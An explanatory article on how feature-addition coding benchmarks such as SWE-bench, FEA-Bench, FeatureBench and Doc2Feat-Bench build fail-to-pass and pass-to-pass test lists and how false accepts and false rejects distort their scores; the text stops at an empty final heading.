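# How feature-addition benchmarks grade AI-written code patches with fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

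## What the benchmarks ask for and how a patch is graded

Feature-addition benchmarks measure how well a language model can extend existing software. In each task, the model is given a real project as it stood at some point in the past and must add a function that the project's developers later wrote. A script then runs tests on the model's code. Some of these tests fail on the old version of the project and should pass once the feature exists, while others pass on the old version and should still pass. The task counts as solved if all the tests pass. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this way of grading language models with 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects. Most of those tasks were bug fixes, and later benchmarks applied the method to features.

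A repository contains a software project's code and the history of its changes. Each entry in that history is a commit, and anyone with a copy of the repository can restore the files to their state at any commit. On GitHub, the website that hosts the projects in question, users report bugs and request features in short posts called issues. To address an issue, a developer writes code and submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers review and may merge.

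A patch is a set of edits to a repository's files, written as text, with a plus sign before each line to add and a minus sign before each line to remove. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one part of a program with a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. Developers often submit new tests in the same pull request as the new code. The benchmarks depend on this habit and split each such merged pull request into two patches. The gold patch is the developers' code change, which serves as the reference solution, and the test patch contains their changes to the project's tests. The base commit is the state of the repository just before the change.

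### What counts as a feature

*Doc2Feat-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature addition as a change that introduces or extends a capability visible from outside the program. This includes a new button or export to a new file format, but excludes bug fixes, performance tuning and refactoring, which rearranges code without changing what it does. To apply the definition, the benchmark uses only release-note entries that the projects' developers labelled as features or enhancements.

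Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look at the code instead. Their benchmark, *FEA-Bench*, includes a pull request only if new functions or classes (a class bundles data with the functions that work on it) make up more than a quarter of the lines edited in the gold patch. GPT-4o must also classify the pull request's purpose as a new feature, based on its description. These criteria select slightly different changes from those of Jiang and colleagues. For example, a new option on an existing function may well count as a feature for Jiang and colleagues, but *FEA-Bench* excludes it if it needs no new function or class.

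The difference between features and bug fixes matters for grading mainly because tests call functions by name. A bug fix usually changes the inside of an existing function, so a test can call it by its existing name. Features tend to add new functions. Li and colleagues count an average of 4.49 new functions and 128.5 edited lines per task in FEA-Bench, compared with 0.73 and 37.7 in SWE-bench. The tests therefore have more to cover, and a model has more that it can reasonably name or arrange in its own way.

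Most studies of the grading method use SWE-bench, where only a minority of tasks add features. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at about 18–22%. The share is lower in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites an Amazon analysis that found 87% bug fixes, 9% feature requests and 4% refactorings. Findings about SWE-bench are therefore mostly about bug fixes and may not hold for features.

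### One grading run

The model starts with a copy of the repository at the base commit and a task description. In SWE-bench, the description is the text of the issue, which averages 195 words. Jiang and colleagues instead use the developers' change to the project's documentation. Li and colleagues provide the text of the pull request and the names and inputs of the new functions. Zhou and colleagues provide a statement of the required behaviour and the exact interface, meaning the names, inputs and outputs that other code will use when it calls the feature.

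The model receives neither the gold patch nor the test patch. It has the project's older tests, which are part of the repository, and a model that can run commands may use them to check that it has not broken anything. It has no tests for the new feature unless it writes them. When it finishes, it submits a patch.

Two lists of tests belong to each task. The benchmark's builders draw them up beforehand by running the tests with and without the gold patch. Fail-to-pass tests (F2P) fail before the gold patch and pass after it, and they check that the feature works. Pass-to-pass tests (P2P) pass both times and check that old behaviour survives. Grading begins again from a clean copy of the repository, and in the procedure of Jimenez and colleagues it goes as follows:

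1. The script sets the repository back to the base commit and installs the project with the other software that it needs.
2. It applies the test patch, which puts the developers' new tests in place.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch does not fit the files, the script tries to repair its formatting and applies it once more. A second failure means a score of zero.
4. It runs the test files that the test patch touched and reads from the log which tests passed.
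5. It looks for every F2P and P2P test in that log. A test that is missing counts as failed.

The task is resolved only if every test on both lists passes. The median SWE-bench task has one F2P test and 51 P2P tests, and some tasks have thousands of tests. Other graders may add the test files after the model's patch instead of before it, which can change the verdict only if the model has edited those files.

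Software engineers use the word oracle for whatever decides whether a program's behaviour is correct. Here the oracle consists only of the two lists of tests. The script does not compare the model's patch with the gold patch, so the model can solve the task differently. The script does not use the task description either. A patch can therefore pass without doing something the description asks for, as long as no test covers it. A patch will also fail if it lacks something a test requires, even if the description never mentions it. The script also skips any of the project's test files that the original pull request did not change, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*

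Not every benchmark uses both lists. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) reports that SWE-bench and FeatureBench run regression checks (tests of old behaviour) alongside the tests aimed at the task, while Harvest uses F2P tests. *WideSWE* (2026), a new benchmark for changes that span several repositories, still uses both lists and reports separate F2P and P2P pass rates for both bug fixes and features.

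### A small example

Suppose that a Python library can export tables as CSV, a text format with one line per row and commas between the cells. The task description asks for export to JSON as well, another text format, and specifies a list with one record per row and the column names as labels. The developers' gold patch adds a function `to_json` to the file that already holds `to_csv`. Their test patch adds two tests to the existing test file:

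```python
def test_json_two_rows():
    text = export.to_json(["item", "count"], [["pen", 3], ["cup", 1]])
    assert json.loads(text) == [{"item": "pen", "count": 3},
                                {"item": "cup", "count": 1}]

def test_json_no_rows():
    text = export.to_json(["item", "count"], [])
    assert json.loads(text) == []
```

`json.loads` turns the JSON text back into data, and `assert` makes the test fail if the comparison after it is false. Both tests are F2P because they fail at the base commit, where `to_json` does not exist, and pass with the gold patch. The file also has three older tests of `to_csv`, which are P2P because they pass both before and after the patch. They check an ordinary table, a table without rows, and a cell that contains a comma, which CSV export has to put in quotation marks so that it is not read as two cells.

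Four models now submit patches.

| Patch | F2P passed | P2P passed | Verdict | Does it do what was asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, function named `to_json` | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | resolved | yes |
| B: correct, function named `export_json` | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 | not resolved | yes |
| C: works only for simple cells like those in the tests | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | resolved | no |
| D: JSON works, CSV export loses its quotation marks | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | not resolved | no |

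The verdicts on A and D are right. In patch D, the model merged the cell-writing code for the two formats and lost the special treatment of commas. The F2P tests do not cover CSV export, so this patch would have passed without the P2P tests.

Patch B is a false reject, a correct patch that fails the tests. The description never named the function, so `export_json` was as valid as any other name, and the tests are too strict because they reject a patch that does what the description requires. The result also doesn't distinguish B from an empty patch. Jimenez and colleagues sort test results into six outcomes, and B, which passed every P2P test but no F2P test, falls under "No-Op", their term for a patch without any effect. They kept such cases out of SWE-bench by dropping every task whose tests call a function or class that the gold patch introduces. A feature benchmark that did this would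 lose many of its tasks, so Li and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues put the names in the task description, and Jiang and colleagues offer them as optional hints.

Besides names, a test can require other details that the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, in which the issue reported that a function ignored one of its arguments. The F2P test required a warning that the argument would be removed in a later version. The issue didn't mention this warning, but the test required the exact wording that the developers had agreed on while discussing the pull request.

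Patch C is a false accept, a wrong patch that passes. It assembles the JSON text by hand and produces invalid JSON when a cell contains a quotation mark. Neither F2P test includes such a cell, so the tests are too weak to reject a patch that does not do what the description requires. Wang and colleagues give a real case, again from a bug fix, in the algebra library sympy. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point in the plane crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were whole numbers. One tool's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The crash went away and the tests passed, but the library now accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which the gold patch still rejects.

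### Where the scheme comes from

The pairing of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests is older than language models that write code. It comes from automated program repair, which builds tools to fix bugs without a programmer. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, a 2009 paper by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, described a tool that takes a faulty program, a "negative" test that shows the fault, and several "positive" tests that already pass. The paper's example program computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, it prints the right answer, 55, but then runs forever. A variant that prints the second number and stops would pass the negative test, but given 1071 and 1029 it would print 1029 instead of 21. A positive test with those two numbers rules it out.

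The tool makes many altered copies of the program, runs the tests on each, keeps the copies that pass more tests, alters those again, and stops when one copy passes them all. It therefore uses the tests both to guide the search and to check the result. Smith, Barr and colleagues objected in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015) that evaluating a patch with the same tests used to produce it cannot distinguish correct patches from patches that merely fit those tests.

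Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) showed how large the gap could be when they examined repair tools' patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They called a patch "plausible" if it gives the right output on every input in the test suite. The developers of GenProg, which grew out of the 2009 work, had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of the 55, no reported patch was even plausible, because some of the checking scripts checked only whether the program finished without an error code. GenProg had a correct patch for 2 of the 105 defects. Of its 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. Qi and colleagues also built a tool that only deletes functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, more than GenProg in both cases.

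Those figures do not apply directly to features. Deleting code will rarely make a patch pass the F2P tests for a new feature, since the feature has to exist before a test can call it. A wrong patch is more likely to be like C, which builds the feature too narrowly.

Jimenez and colleagues kept the two kinds of test but changed who sees them. A repair tool could run the failing test repeatedly, whereas a language model writes its patch without seeing the test patch. This separation is imperfect because the repositories are public. Brand and Denain think it safe to assume that current models have trained on the code in SWE-bench Verified and on later changes to it. Zhou and colleagues forbid the model to visit certain web addresses, and Jiang and colleagues mask links and pull request numbers in the description. Where the tests do stay hidden, a model cannot search for gaps in them, and a patch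 like C passes only because its errors happen to fall where the tests don't check. However, hiding the tests makes patch B more likely, because the model can't run them and discover that the name `to_json` is missing. A repair tool would have found this the first time it ran the tests.

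## How the two sets of tests are taken from a repository

Benchmark builders sort the developers' tests by how each result changes once the gold patch is applied. Nobody has to read the tests, so the method is practical for thousands of tasks. But a test can fail on the old code for reasons that have little to do with the feature and still be counted as a test of the feature.

### Two runs, four outcomes

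Jimenez and colleagues begin with merged pull requests that resolve an issue and change at least one file with a word such as "test" in its path. They split each pull request into a test patch, which contains the changes to such files, and a gold patch, which contains all other changes. For each candidate, a script applies the test patch to the base commit, as in grading, runs the test files that the patch touched and saves the log. It then applies the gold patch, in place of the model's patch used in grading, reruns the same tests and saves a second log.

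A candidate is dropped if any step fails, which happens to about half of them. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests, of which 11,407 became candidates and 2,294 became tasks.

The test patch is in place during both runs, so the gold patch is the only difference between them. As a result, either list can contain both old and new tests. If the developers changed the expected result in an old test to match the new feature, that test fails on the old code and becomes F2P. A test they added for something that already worked passes both times and becomes P2P.

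Some tests fail both before and after the gold patch is applied, for instance because they need a network connection that the machine lacks. Others pass on the old code but fail with the gold patch, perhaps because the developers broke something or because the test gives random results. Jimenez and colleagues record both groups but ignore them in grading, so changing the result of such a test doesn't affect a model's grade. Li and colleagues instead drop the whole task if any test still fails with the gold patch, since every test should pass in a correctly installed project.

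A test that passes or fails at random can also end up on the wrong list. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by running the tests several times with the gold patch and dropping any task whose tests did not pass every time.

### Tests that cannot start

The first run causes trouble for features because their tests refer to code that does not exist yet. How much goes wrong depends on where the test file mentions the missing code. In the earlier example of JSON export, the two new tests call `export.to_json`. On the old code each of them starts, reaches the missing function and stops with an AttributeError, Python's error for a name that a module or object lacks. The three CSV tests in the same file run normally. Now suppose that the developers had put this line at the top of the test file:

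```python
from export import to_csv, to_json
```

Python's usual test runner, pytest, has to load a file before it can find the tests in it. Loading stops at this line with an ImportError because `to_json` does not exist, so none of the five tests runs.

Jimenez and colleagues ban tests of new functions and classes because, they argue, even a human programmer might be unable to guess the names. They enforce the ban by searching the first log for both errors and discarding any task that has either one. The rule suits bug fixes, but Li and colleagues consider the errors almost inevitable in feature tasks and keep the tasks. Jiang and colleagues keep them too. They found such errors in the first log of 276 of the 634 tasks in Doc2Feat-Bench (formerly NoCode-bench), so the SWE-bench rule would have removed 44% of the benchmark.

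*SWE-Factory* (2025), a paper on setting up test environments automatically, also makes the case for discarding these tasks. Its experiments produced 778 cases in which a project's tests seemed to go from failing to passing. In 60 of them, the tests could not run the first time, an outcome the paper calls "error2pass". One of the 60 comes from attrs, a Python library for writing classes. The gold patch adds a function named `to_bool`, which the test file imports. The first run crashed before any test started, and all 21 tests passed in the second run. A correct function named `to_boolean` would therefore fail, as patch B does.

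The 8% share is much lower than the 44% in Doc2Feat-Bench, but the two figures measure different things. The tasks in *SWE-Factory* come from issues, and its 60 cases include only runs in which no test could start. Jiang and colleagues also count tasks in which a single test raises an AttributeError. Some of the 60 cases may also be repeats, because three models prepared environments for the same set of issues.

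The objection concerns names, and it loses most of its force once the task description supplies them. Another problem remains, which is how to sort the older tests in a file that did not load. Jiang and colleagues define an F2P test as one that changes from failed to passed, and Li and colleagues record the status of each test before and after the gold patch. Neither account settles the status of a test that never ran. With the import line at the top of the file, the five tests in the example could end up in any of these ways:

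| How the builders treat a test that did not run | F2P tests | P2P tests |
|---|---|---|
| As failed | 5 | 0 |
| As having no result | 0, so the task drops out | 0 |
| Only new tests can be F2P; older tests keep their result from a run without the test patch | 2 | 3 |

Jiang and colleagues write that tests which refer to missing components naturally fail before the gold patch is applied, which suggests the first row. The grading script from Jimenez and colleagues also suggests it, because the script counts a missing test as failed. Under that rule, all three CSV tests become F2P although they do not test the feature.

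*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a task from the SWE-rebench collection where something like this probably happened. The issue was a request to rename a library's class from `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, as Python itself had done. The task has 20 F2P tests and no P2P tests, but only two places in the test code involve the new name, an import line at the top of the file and a single assertion. A patch with one added line, `EnumType = EnumMeta`, passed all 20 tests, even though it only gave the old class a second name. This task is neither a bug fix nor a feature, but a feature test file with the same kind of import line would behave the same way.

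The sorting changes how thorough the F2P tests appear and distorts any separate pass rate for the two lists, but it does not affect the verdict on a patch, because a task is resolved only if every test on both lists passes. Moving the older tests to the P2P list does not fully fix these problems. Patch B, the correct patch that named its function `export_json`, prevents the test file from loading, so the three CSV tests would fail in grading even though CSV export still works. A reader of the P2P results would wrongly conclude that the patch broke CSV export.

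*SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 11,133 tasks in eleven programming languages, runs the tests on the untouched base commit, on the base commit with the test patch, and on the complete pull request. If the project does not build with the test patch because something is missing, the pipeline classifies the task as a feature request and counts a test as F2P only if the pull request added it and it passes in the final run. This keeps older tests off the F2P list, even though they also fail when the build breaks. The run on the untouched commit shows which of these older tests passed before the change.

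Under this rule, a new test of old behaviour counts as F2P, because no run shows that it would have passed without the feature. A failed build also doesn't identify every feature. The original tests in the example call `export.to_json` and fail one at a time, so the pipeline would treat JSON export as a bug fix.

### Features found in a project's history

FEA-Bench and Doc2Feat-Bench both consist of pull requests in which developers added a feature. For FEA-Bench, Li and colleagues started from a list of 8,000 popular Python packages and kept about 600 that had a licence and more than 1,000 pull requests. Because writing installation instructions for each project would have taken a long time, they tried one standard installation on each project's first 20 pull requests that changed test files, and kept the project if the tests passed for at least one. This left 101 projects, to which they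 added 18 from SWE-bench.

Next they compared the Python files before and after each gold patch and listed the new functions and classes. They set the threshold for this new code at only 25% of the edited lines because a feature usually also needs changes to existing code. In the finished benchmark, new functions and classes average 68% of the edited lines, and each task has about 41 other edited lines. After applying both selection criteria, removing very long gold patches and running the tests, they had 1,401 tasks from 83 projects.

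The model receives the names and inputs of every new function and class as signatures, such as `def to_json(columns, rows)`. A fuller version of the description adds the developers' documentation of the new code. The signatures come from the gold patch and include functions that the tests never call, so they also give the model part of the developers' design.

Jiang and colleagues rely on release notes, the lists of changes that developers publish with each new version. They examined the twelve projects in SWE-bench and kept the ten whose notes mark which changes are features and link them to pull requests. Of the 3,263 pull requests found this way, 1,571 changed source code, tests and documentation and predated a cut-off in August 2024. Running the tests reduced these to 634 tasks, and a human-checked subset has 114.

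Since the task description is a change to the documentation, which is for users, it may omit names that the tests need. Jiang and colleagues find these names by comparing sets. Let F be the set of names in the source files that the gold patch changes, and T the set of names in the test files that the test patch changes, both at the base commit. Let F′ and T′ be the same sets after applying both patches, and let D be the names that appear in the documentation change. Then:

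- ΔF = F′ − F contains the names that are new in the source files.
- ΔT = T′ − T contains the names that are new in the test files.
- (ΔF ∩ ΔT) − D contains the names that are new in both and absent from the documentation. These are the identifier hints.

Suppose the gold patch in the example adds `to_json` and a helper function, `quote_text`. Counting only functions, ΔF is {`to_json`, `quote_text`}. The test files gain the names of the two test functions, `loads` from Python's standard library, and `to_json`. Only `to_json` is in both sets. It becomes a hint if the documentation just says that tables can now be exported to JSON, but not if the documentation already names the function. The helper never becomes a hint because the tests don't mention it, so this method reveals less of the gold patch than the signatures in FEA-Bench do.

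It also leaves more room for false rejects. The hint gives the function's name but not its inputs, so a function that took the rows before the column names would fail both JSON tests. The hints can also omit a name if the old test file already used it for something else, because it is then not new in T′. A test may also require something other than a name, such as the exact wording of the warning in the scikit-learn task described earlier. Jiang and colleagues keep the hints optional because each one reveals something about the developers' solution.

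### Features that the builders remove

Zhou and colleagues instead start with a finished project, choose the tests that should be F2P, and remove the code that makes them pass. They do this because developers often spread a feature over several pull requests, which are hard to piece together afterwards. The removed code becomes the gold patch, and the version the model receives may never have existed in the project's history.

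The difficulty is to remove one feature without damaging others. Suppose that `to_json` and `to_csv` both call a function `check_table`, and that each format has its own test file. Deleting everything that the JSON tests execute would break CSV export too. FeatureBench tries to avoid this as follows:

1. The pipeline finds test files that pass on the finished project. It normally takes one of them as F2P and five others, chosen at random, as P2P.
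2. It runs these files while Python records which function calls which. From the record it builds a dependency graph, with one node for each function and a mark on every function that ran during the P2P tests.
3. A language model reads the F2P file and separates the functions that belong to the feature from those that merely support the tests.
4. Starting from the feature's functions, the pipeline follows the calls through the graph. It keeps the functions that have a mark and removes those that do not.
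5. It runs the tests on the reduced project, where every P2P test must pass and every F2P test must fail. It then restores the removed code, and all the tests must pass.

If the CSV test file is among the five P2P files, `check_table` is marked and stays. Otherwise, the pipeline may remove `check_table` along with `to_json`, and the model starts from a project in which CSV export is already broken. Step 5 would not detect this because it runs only the same five P2P files.

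Import errors cause less confusion here than in FEA-Bench or Doc2Feat-Bench because each test file belongs entirely to one list. Older tests therefore do not move from P2P to F2P when their file fails to load.

The pipeline also writes the task description. It takes the interface from the removed code and the required behaviour from the developers' comments on each function. A language model writes any comments that are missing. Zhou and colleagues say this guarantees that a correct implementation will pass all the tests, but that is too strong, because a comment can easily omit a special case or an error message that the tests check. An exact interface does rule out a false reject like patch B.

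The pipeline produced 3,825 test environments from 24 projects. Zhou and colleagues kept 200 tasks for the benchmark. Each task requires writing more than 100 lines of code, has at least ten F2P tests, and uses test files that the developers first committed after May 2022.

### Descriptions written to match the tests

SWE-bench Pro, like SWE-bench, takes its tests from project history. Deng and colleagues look for pairs of consecutive commits that resolve an issue. The older commit becomes the base commit, and the difference between the two supplies the test patch and the gold patch. The original issue does not need to be well written, because people rewrite the task description afterwards to fit the tests.

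The writers begin each description with a problem statement, which they assemble from the issue, the pull request and the commit messages. They then list requirements, using details from the gold patch and the tests. For a web service, a requirement might specify the addresses it should respond at. If the tests call new classes or functions, the description also gives their names. The requirements specify how the program should behave and leave the implementation to the model.

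People also check every F2P test and drop it if it is irrelevant to the description or too broad. If no test survives, they drop the task. Both measures reduce false rejects, because they either tell the model what a test expects or remove the test. Neither helps when the tests are too weak, and dropping a test can weaken the set further. They also make the task easier in a way that matters for features, because a programmer who receives a vague request has to work out what the user wants. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their setting does not measure this ability.

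SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. 731 are public, 858 are kept private so that the builders can later check whether models have merely adapted to the public ones, and 276 come from the private code of start-up companies. Gold patches average 107 lines across about four files. The tasks include bug fixes as well as features, so the overall score doesn't measure feature addition alone.

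### Tests written from a specification

The tests described so far all come from the projects' own developers, who usually write a test with their own solution in front of them, so it can easily require details that only their solution has. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead write new tests for their benchmark, FeatureLoop, with the help of AI agents. Each task starts from at least two public issues that share a goal. The researchers turn this goal into a specification that lists the user's actions or inputs, the expected results, the old behaviour to preserve, and the places where a user can observe the outcome.

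One author writes the tests from this specification, and another writes a reference solution from it in a separate workspace, so the tests cannot copy accidental details of the solution. Before anyone writes the solution, the builders run the tests on later versions of the public project. If any of those versions already does everything the task requires, the builders drop the task, because a model could have been exposed to the answer.

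A FeatureLoop task has two to eight stages, each of which adds requirements. The tests for a new requirement must fail on the reference solution for the previous stage and pass on the solutions for their own stage and all later ones. Each of these tests is therefore F2P in its own stage and P2P in later stages. If the first stage asked for JSON export and the second for an option to leave out empty cells, the original JSON tests would have to keep passing in the second stage. A separate set of tests covers what the project could do before the task began.

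Running the tests on the old and new code shows only that they can distinguish one solution from no solution. For selected tasks, Feng and colleagues therefore also run the tests on other correct solutions, to find tests so strict that they reject correct code, and on deliberately faulty solutions, to find tests too weak to catch the faults.

A feature task in *Arctic-SWE* asks for a property that is true if a Python import starts with a dot, as in `from .tools import x`, and false otherwise. A faulty patch looked for a dot anywhere in the name, so it also returned true for `import foo.bar`, which the issue explicitly rules out. The patch passed all three F2P tests and all 57 P2P tests because none of them included a name with a dot in the middle. The usual two runs could not have exposed this gap, since the tests had failed on the old code and passed with the gold patch, as expected.

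Feng and colleagues then have people review each task, let four models attempt it, and use the attempts to look for faults in the tests. This work limits the benchmark to 61 tasks from 34 repositories. The builders take each feature's goal and initial scope from public issues, but add further requirements of their own that seem compatible with the project. By contrast, tests from a project's history accompany a feature that its developers wanted and merged.

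### Three meanings of "feature implementation"

How builders collect tasks also determines what their benchmark counts as a feature. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) compared the gold patches of 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. Two consist of issues, mostly bug fixes. The other three are FEA-Bench, FeatureBench and FeatBench. FeatBench has 156 tasks and is unrelated to Doc2Feat-Bench, despite the similar name.

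FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench use "feature implementation" for different kinds of change. FEA-Bench requires new functions or classes. FeatBench accepts only pull requests that modify existing functions without adding or deleting any, so hardly any task could qualify for both FEA-Bench and FeatBench. In FeatureBench, the model has to replace a large block of code that the benchmark's builders removed. FEA-Bench and most FeatureBench tasks give the model signatures. FeatBench doesn't, but signatures are less necessary there because its tests can call functions that already exist.

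Shayanfar and colleagues then measured the gold patches in three respects:

- **Spread:** the share of the repository's folders that the patch reaches.
- **Novelty:** the number of added lines divided by the number of added and deleted lines.
- **Centrality:** a combined measure of how closely the changed code is connected to the rest of the project, how often developers had recently changed it, and how large and complex it is.

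A statistical procedure sorted the five benchmarks into groups on each measure. The three feature benchmarks never all fell into the same group, and every pair among the five differed on at least two measures. The procedure can separate benchmarks that differ by only 0.2 standard deviations, so the grouping alone does not show that the tasks are very different. The selection rules are stronger evidence because they exclude whole kinds of change. Doc2Feat-Bench, which was not part of the comparison, relies on the developers' own labels and would add a fourth meaning of "feature".

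## What a pass, a fail and a score can mean

A benchmark's headline score is the share of tasks that a model resolved. This can differ from the share of features that the model built correctly, which is how readers tend to interpret the score. How the two differ depends on how the tests relate to the task description.

### Three sets of behaviour

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe this relation with three sets. *T* is the behaviour that the benchmark's tests assert, *P* is the behaviour that the task description requires, and *G* is everything that the gold patch does. TestJack is their tool for finding faults in patches that have already passed, and it assumes that each set lies inside the next:

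T ⊆ P ⊆ G

On this assumption, the tests ask for nothing beyond the description, and the gold patch does everything that the description requires. The gold patch also does more than that, because a description leaves choices open and the developers had to choose something. In the earlier example of JSON export, the sets might look like this:

| Behaviour | Tested (T) | Required (P) | Done by gold patch (G) | Effect on grading |
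|---|---|---|---|---|
| A table without rows gives an empty list | yes | yes | yes | a patch that gets this wrong fails |
| A cell with a quotation mark gives valid JSON | no | yes | yes | patch C passes despite its error |
| Each record stands on its own line | no | no | yes | a patch may lay out the text differently |
| The function has the name `to_json` | yes | no | yes | patch B fails although it is correct |

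Weak tests leave a gap between T and P, and patch C's fault lies in that gap. The name `to_json` violates the assumption that T lies inside P. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that such cases occur but exclude them from their study, so TestJack can find false accepts but not false rejects.

Even when tests are too strict, T lies inside G, because benchmark builders keep only tests that pass with the gold patch. The extra demand is therefore always something the developers happened to do. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django, where a date field crashed if someone submitted a very large year. The issue didn't mention what the fixed code should return, but the test requires exactly the text "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as the field already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test. A new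 feature probably leaves more choices of this kind open than this bug fix did, because it has less existing behaviour to follow.

The gold patch can also fall short of the description, so that P does not lie inside G. Suppose the description of JSON export had asked for dates in a particular format and the developers forgot. A test for that format would fail with the gold patch, so it could not be on either list, and a model's patch would not be penalized for lacking the format too. TestJack also misses such faults, because it discards any new test that the gold patch fails.

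The boundary of P is not always clear either. Some unstated requirements are obvious, such as that JSON export should produce valid JSON, but others are less so. Yao and colleagues describe a task in which a program had to accept a format and a file name separated by a colon, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The gold patch also handles file names that themselves contain a colon, which the description does not mention and no test checks. Any count of wrong patches depends on a rule for judging patches that miss such requirements. If more than half of the models skip an unstated requirement, Yao and colleagues blame the description and do not count the patches as wrong. They concede that models may also skip a clear requirement, for instance because their training gave no credit for behaviour that no test checked.

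### What one verdict shows

A pass shows that the patch does what the task requires on T. If the patch is wrong elsewhere, a single new test can prove it, provided the task description clearly requires what the test checks.

A fail is harder to interpret. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a fail alone doesn't show whether the patch is wrong or is correct but was rejected. Someone has to decide by comparing the patch with a description in ordinary language, which no program can do by running the code. Researchers have therefore found overly strict tests mainly through expert review, which is expensive.

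Some fails have nothing to do with the model's code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, reports that the old grading script could not put the hidden tests in place if the model had edited a fixture, a supporting file that tests rely on. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to this fault on the old version and none after the repair.

### From verdicts to a score

A score can equal the true success rate even when some verdicts are wrong. Of the four patches for JSON export, A and B are correct, but the script marks A and C as resolved. Because it wrongly fails B and wrongly passes C, the score and the true success rate are both 50%.

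Let *c* be the true success rate, meaning the share of tasks for which the model's patch is correct. Let *r* be the false-reject rate, the share of correct patches that fail, and *a* the false-accept rate, the share of wrong patches that pass. The patches that pass are the correct ones that the tests did not reject, plus the wrong ones that they accepted. The score *s* is therefore

s = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

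If half of 100 patches are correct (c = 0.5), and the tests reject 20% of the correct patches (r = 0.2) and accept 20% of the wrong ones (a = 0.2), then 40 correct patches and 10 wrong ones pass. The other 10 correct patches and 40 wrong ones fail. The score is 50%, which matches the true share of correct patches, but one in five passing patches is wrong and one in five failing patches is correct.

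The errors cancel here because there are as many false accepts as false rejects, that is, because cr = (1 − c)a. With the same error rates and a different model, they do not:

| True success rate (c) | Score (s) | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 74% | 3% |

The scores overstate the weak model's ability and understate the strong one's. They still rank the two models correctly, but show a difference of 48 percentage points instead of 80.

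Solving the formula for the true success rate gives

c = (s − a) / (1 − r − a)

as long as r and a add up to less than 1. To use it, a study must measure both error rates. For *r* it needs patches that it knows to be correct from something other than the benchmark's tests, and it counts how many of them fail. For *a* it needs patches that it knows to be wrong, including wrong patches that failed, and it counts how many pass.

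Studies that examine only passing patches measure something else, the share of passes that are wrong, which I will call *w*.

 In the example with c = 0.5, *w* and *a* are both 20%, but only by coincidence. For the weak model in the table, *a* is still 20% while *w* is 69%. A study that also examines failing patches can measure *v*, the share of fails that are correct, and then needs neither error rate:

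c = s(1 − w) + (1 − s)v

Yao and colleagues measured only *w*, the share of passing patches that are wrong, and found it was 34.4% across five benchmarks. Removing those patches from the score *s* leaves *s*(1 − *w*), which equals the true success rate only if every failing patch was really wrong.

The error rates also depend on the model. A weak model whose code crashes will have few false accepts, while a stronger one may make subtle mistakes that the tests miss. A model that memorized the project's code during training may use the same names as the developers and so avoid false rejects. Error rates measured on one model's patches may therefore be wrong for another's. Rates measured on bug fixes may also be wrong for features.

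A very high score limits how many correct patches the tests could have rejected. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which mixes bug fixes and features, Claude Opus 5 fails only four of 642 tasks, so the tests rejected at most four of its correct patches. The score does not limit how many of the 638 passing patches could be wrong.

### All or nothing

Grading is all or nothing, so a patch that fails one of its twenty tests gets the same verdict as an empty patch. This rule makes sense because a single failed test can reveal a serious fault. Patch D passes four of its five tests but fails the fifth because it has broken CSV export for any table that contains a comma.

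The rule is harder to satisfy for large features because they tend to have more tests. Zhou and colleagues count an average of 9.1 F2P tests per task in SWE-bench and 62.7 in the FeatureBench tasks that start from an existing project. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, so that its chance of passing all n tests is 0.95ⁿ. It would then have a 63% chance of passing all the F2P tests in an average SWE-bench task and a 4% chance in an average FeatureBench task of this kind. To have an even chance of passing 63 tests, it would need about a 98.9% chance of passing each one.

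Real tests are not independent. Several may call the same function and fail together if it is missing. If all twenty tests always gave the same result, the probability of passing them all would be 95%, the same as for one test. For real features, the probability is between 36% and 95%, and it is nearer the lower end for features with many separate parts.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition*, found a large gap between single-file and multi-file features on Doc2Feat-Bench Verified, the benchmark's human-checked subset. Their best system resolved 57.38% of the 61 features whose gold patch changes one file, and 18.87% of the 53 that need changes in several. The grading rule cannot fully explain this gap, because multi-file features are also harder to build.

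More tests also change the two error rates. If each of 63 tests had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a correct patch over some detail, only 53% of correct patches would pass them all. Each extra test is also another chance to catch a wrong patch. Large features may therefore have more false rejects and fewer false accepts. The drop in false accepts is less certain, because a large feature also has more requirements, and 63 tests may cover them no better than nine tests cover a small fix.

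### Partial scores

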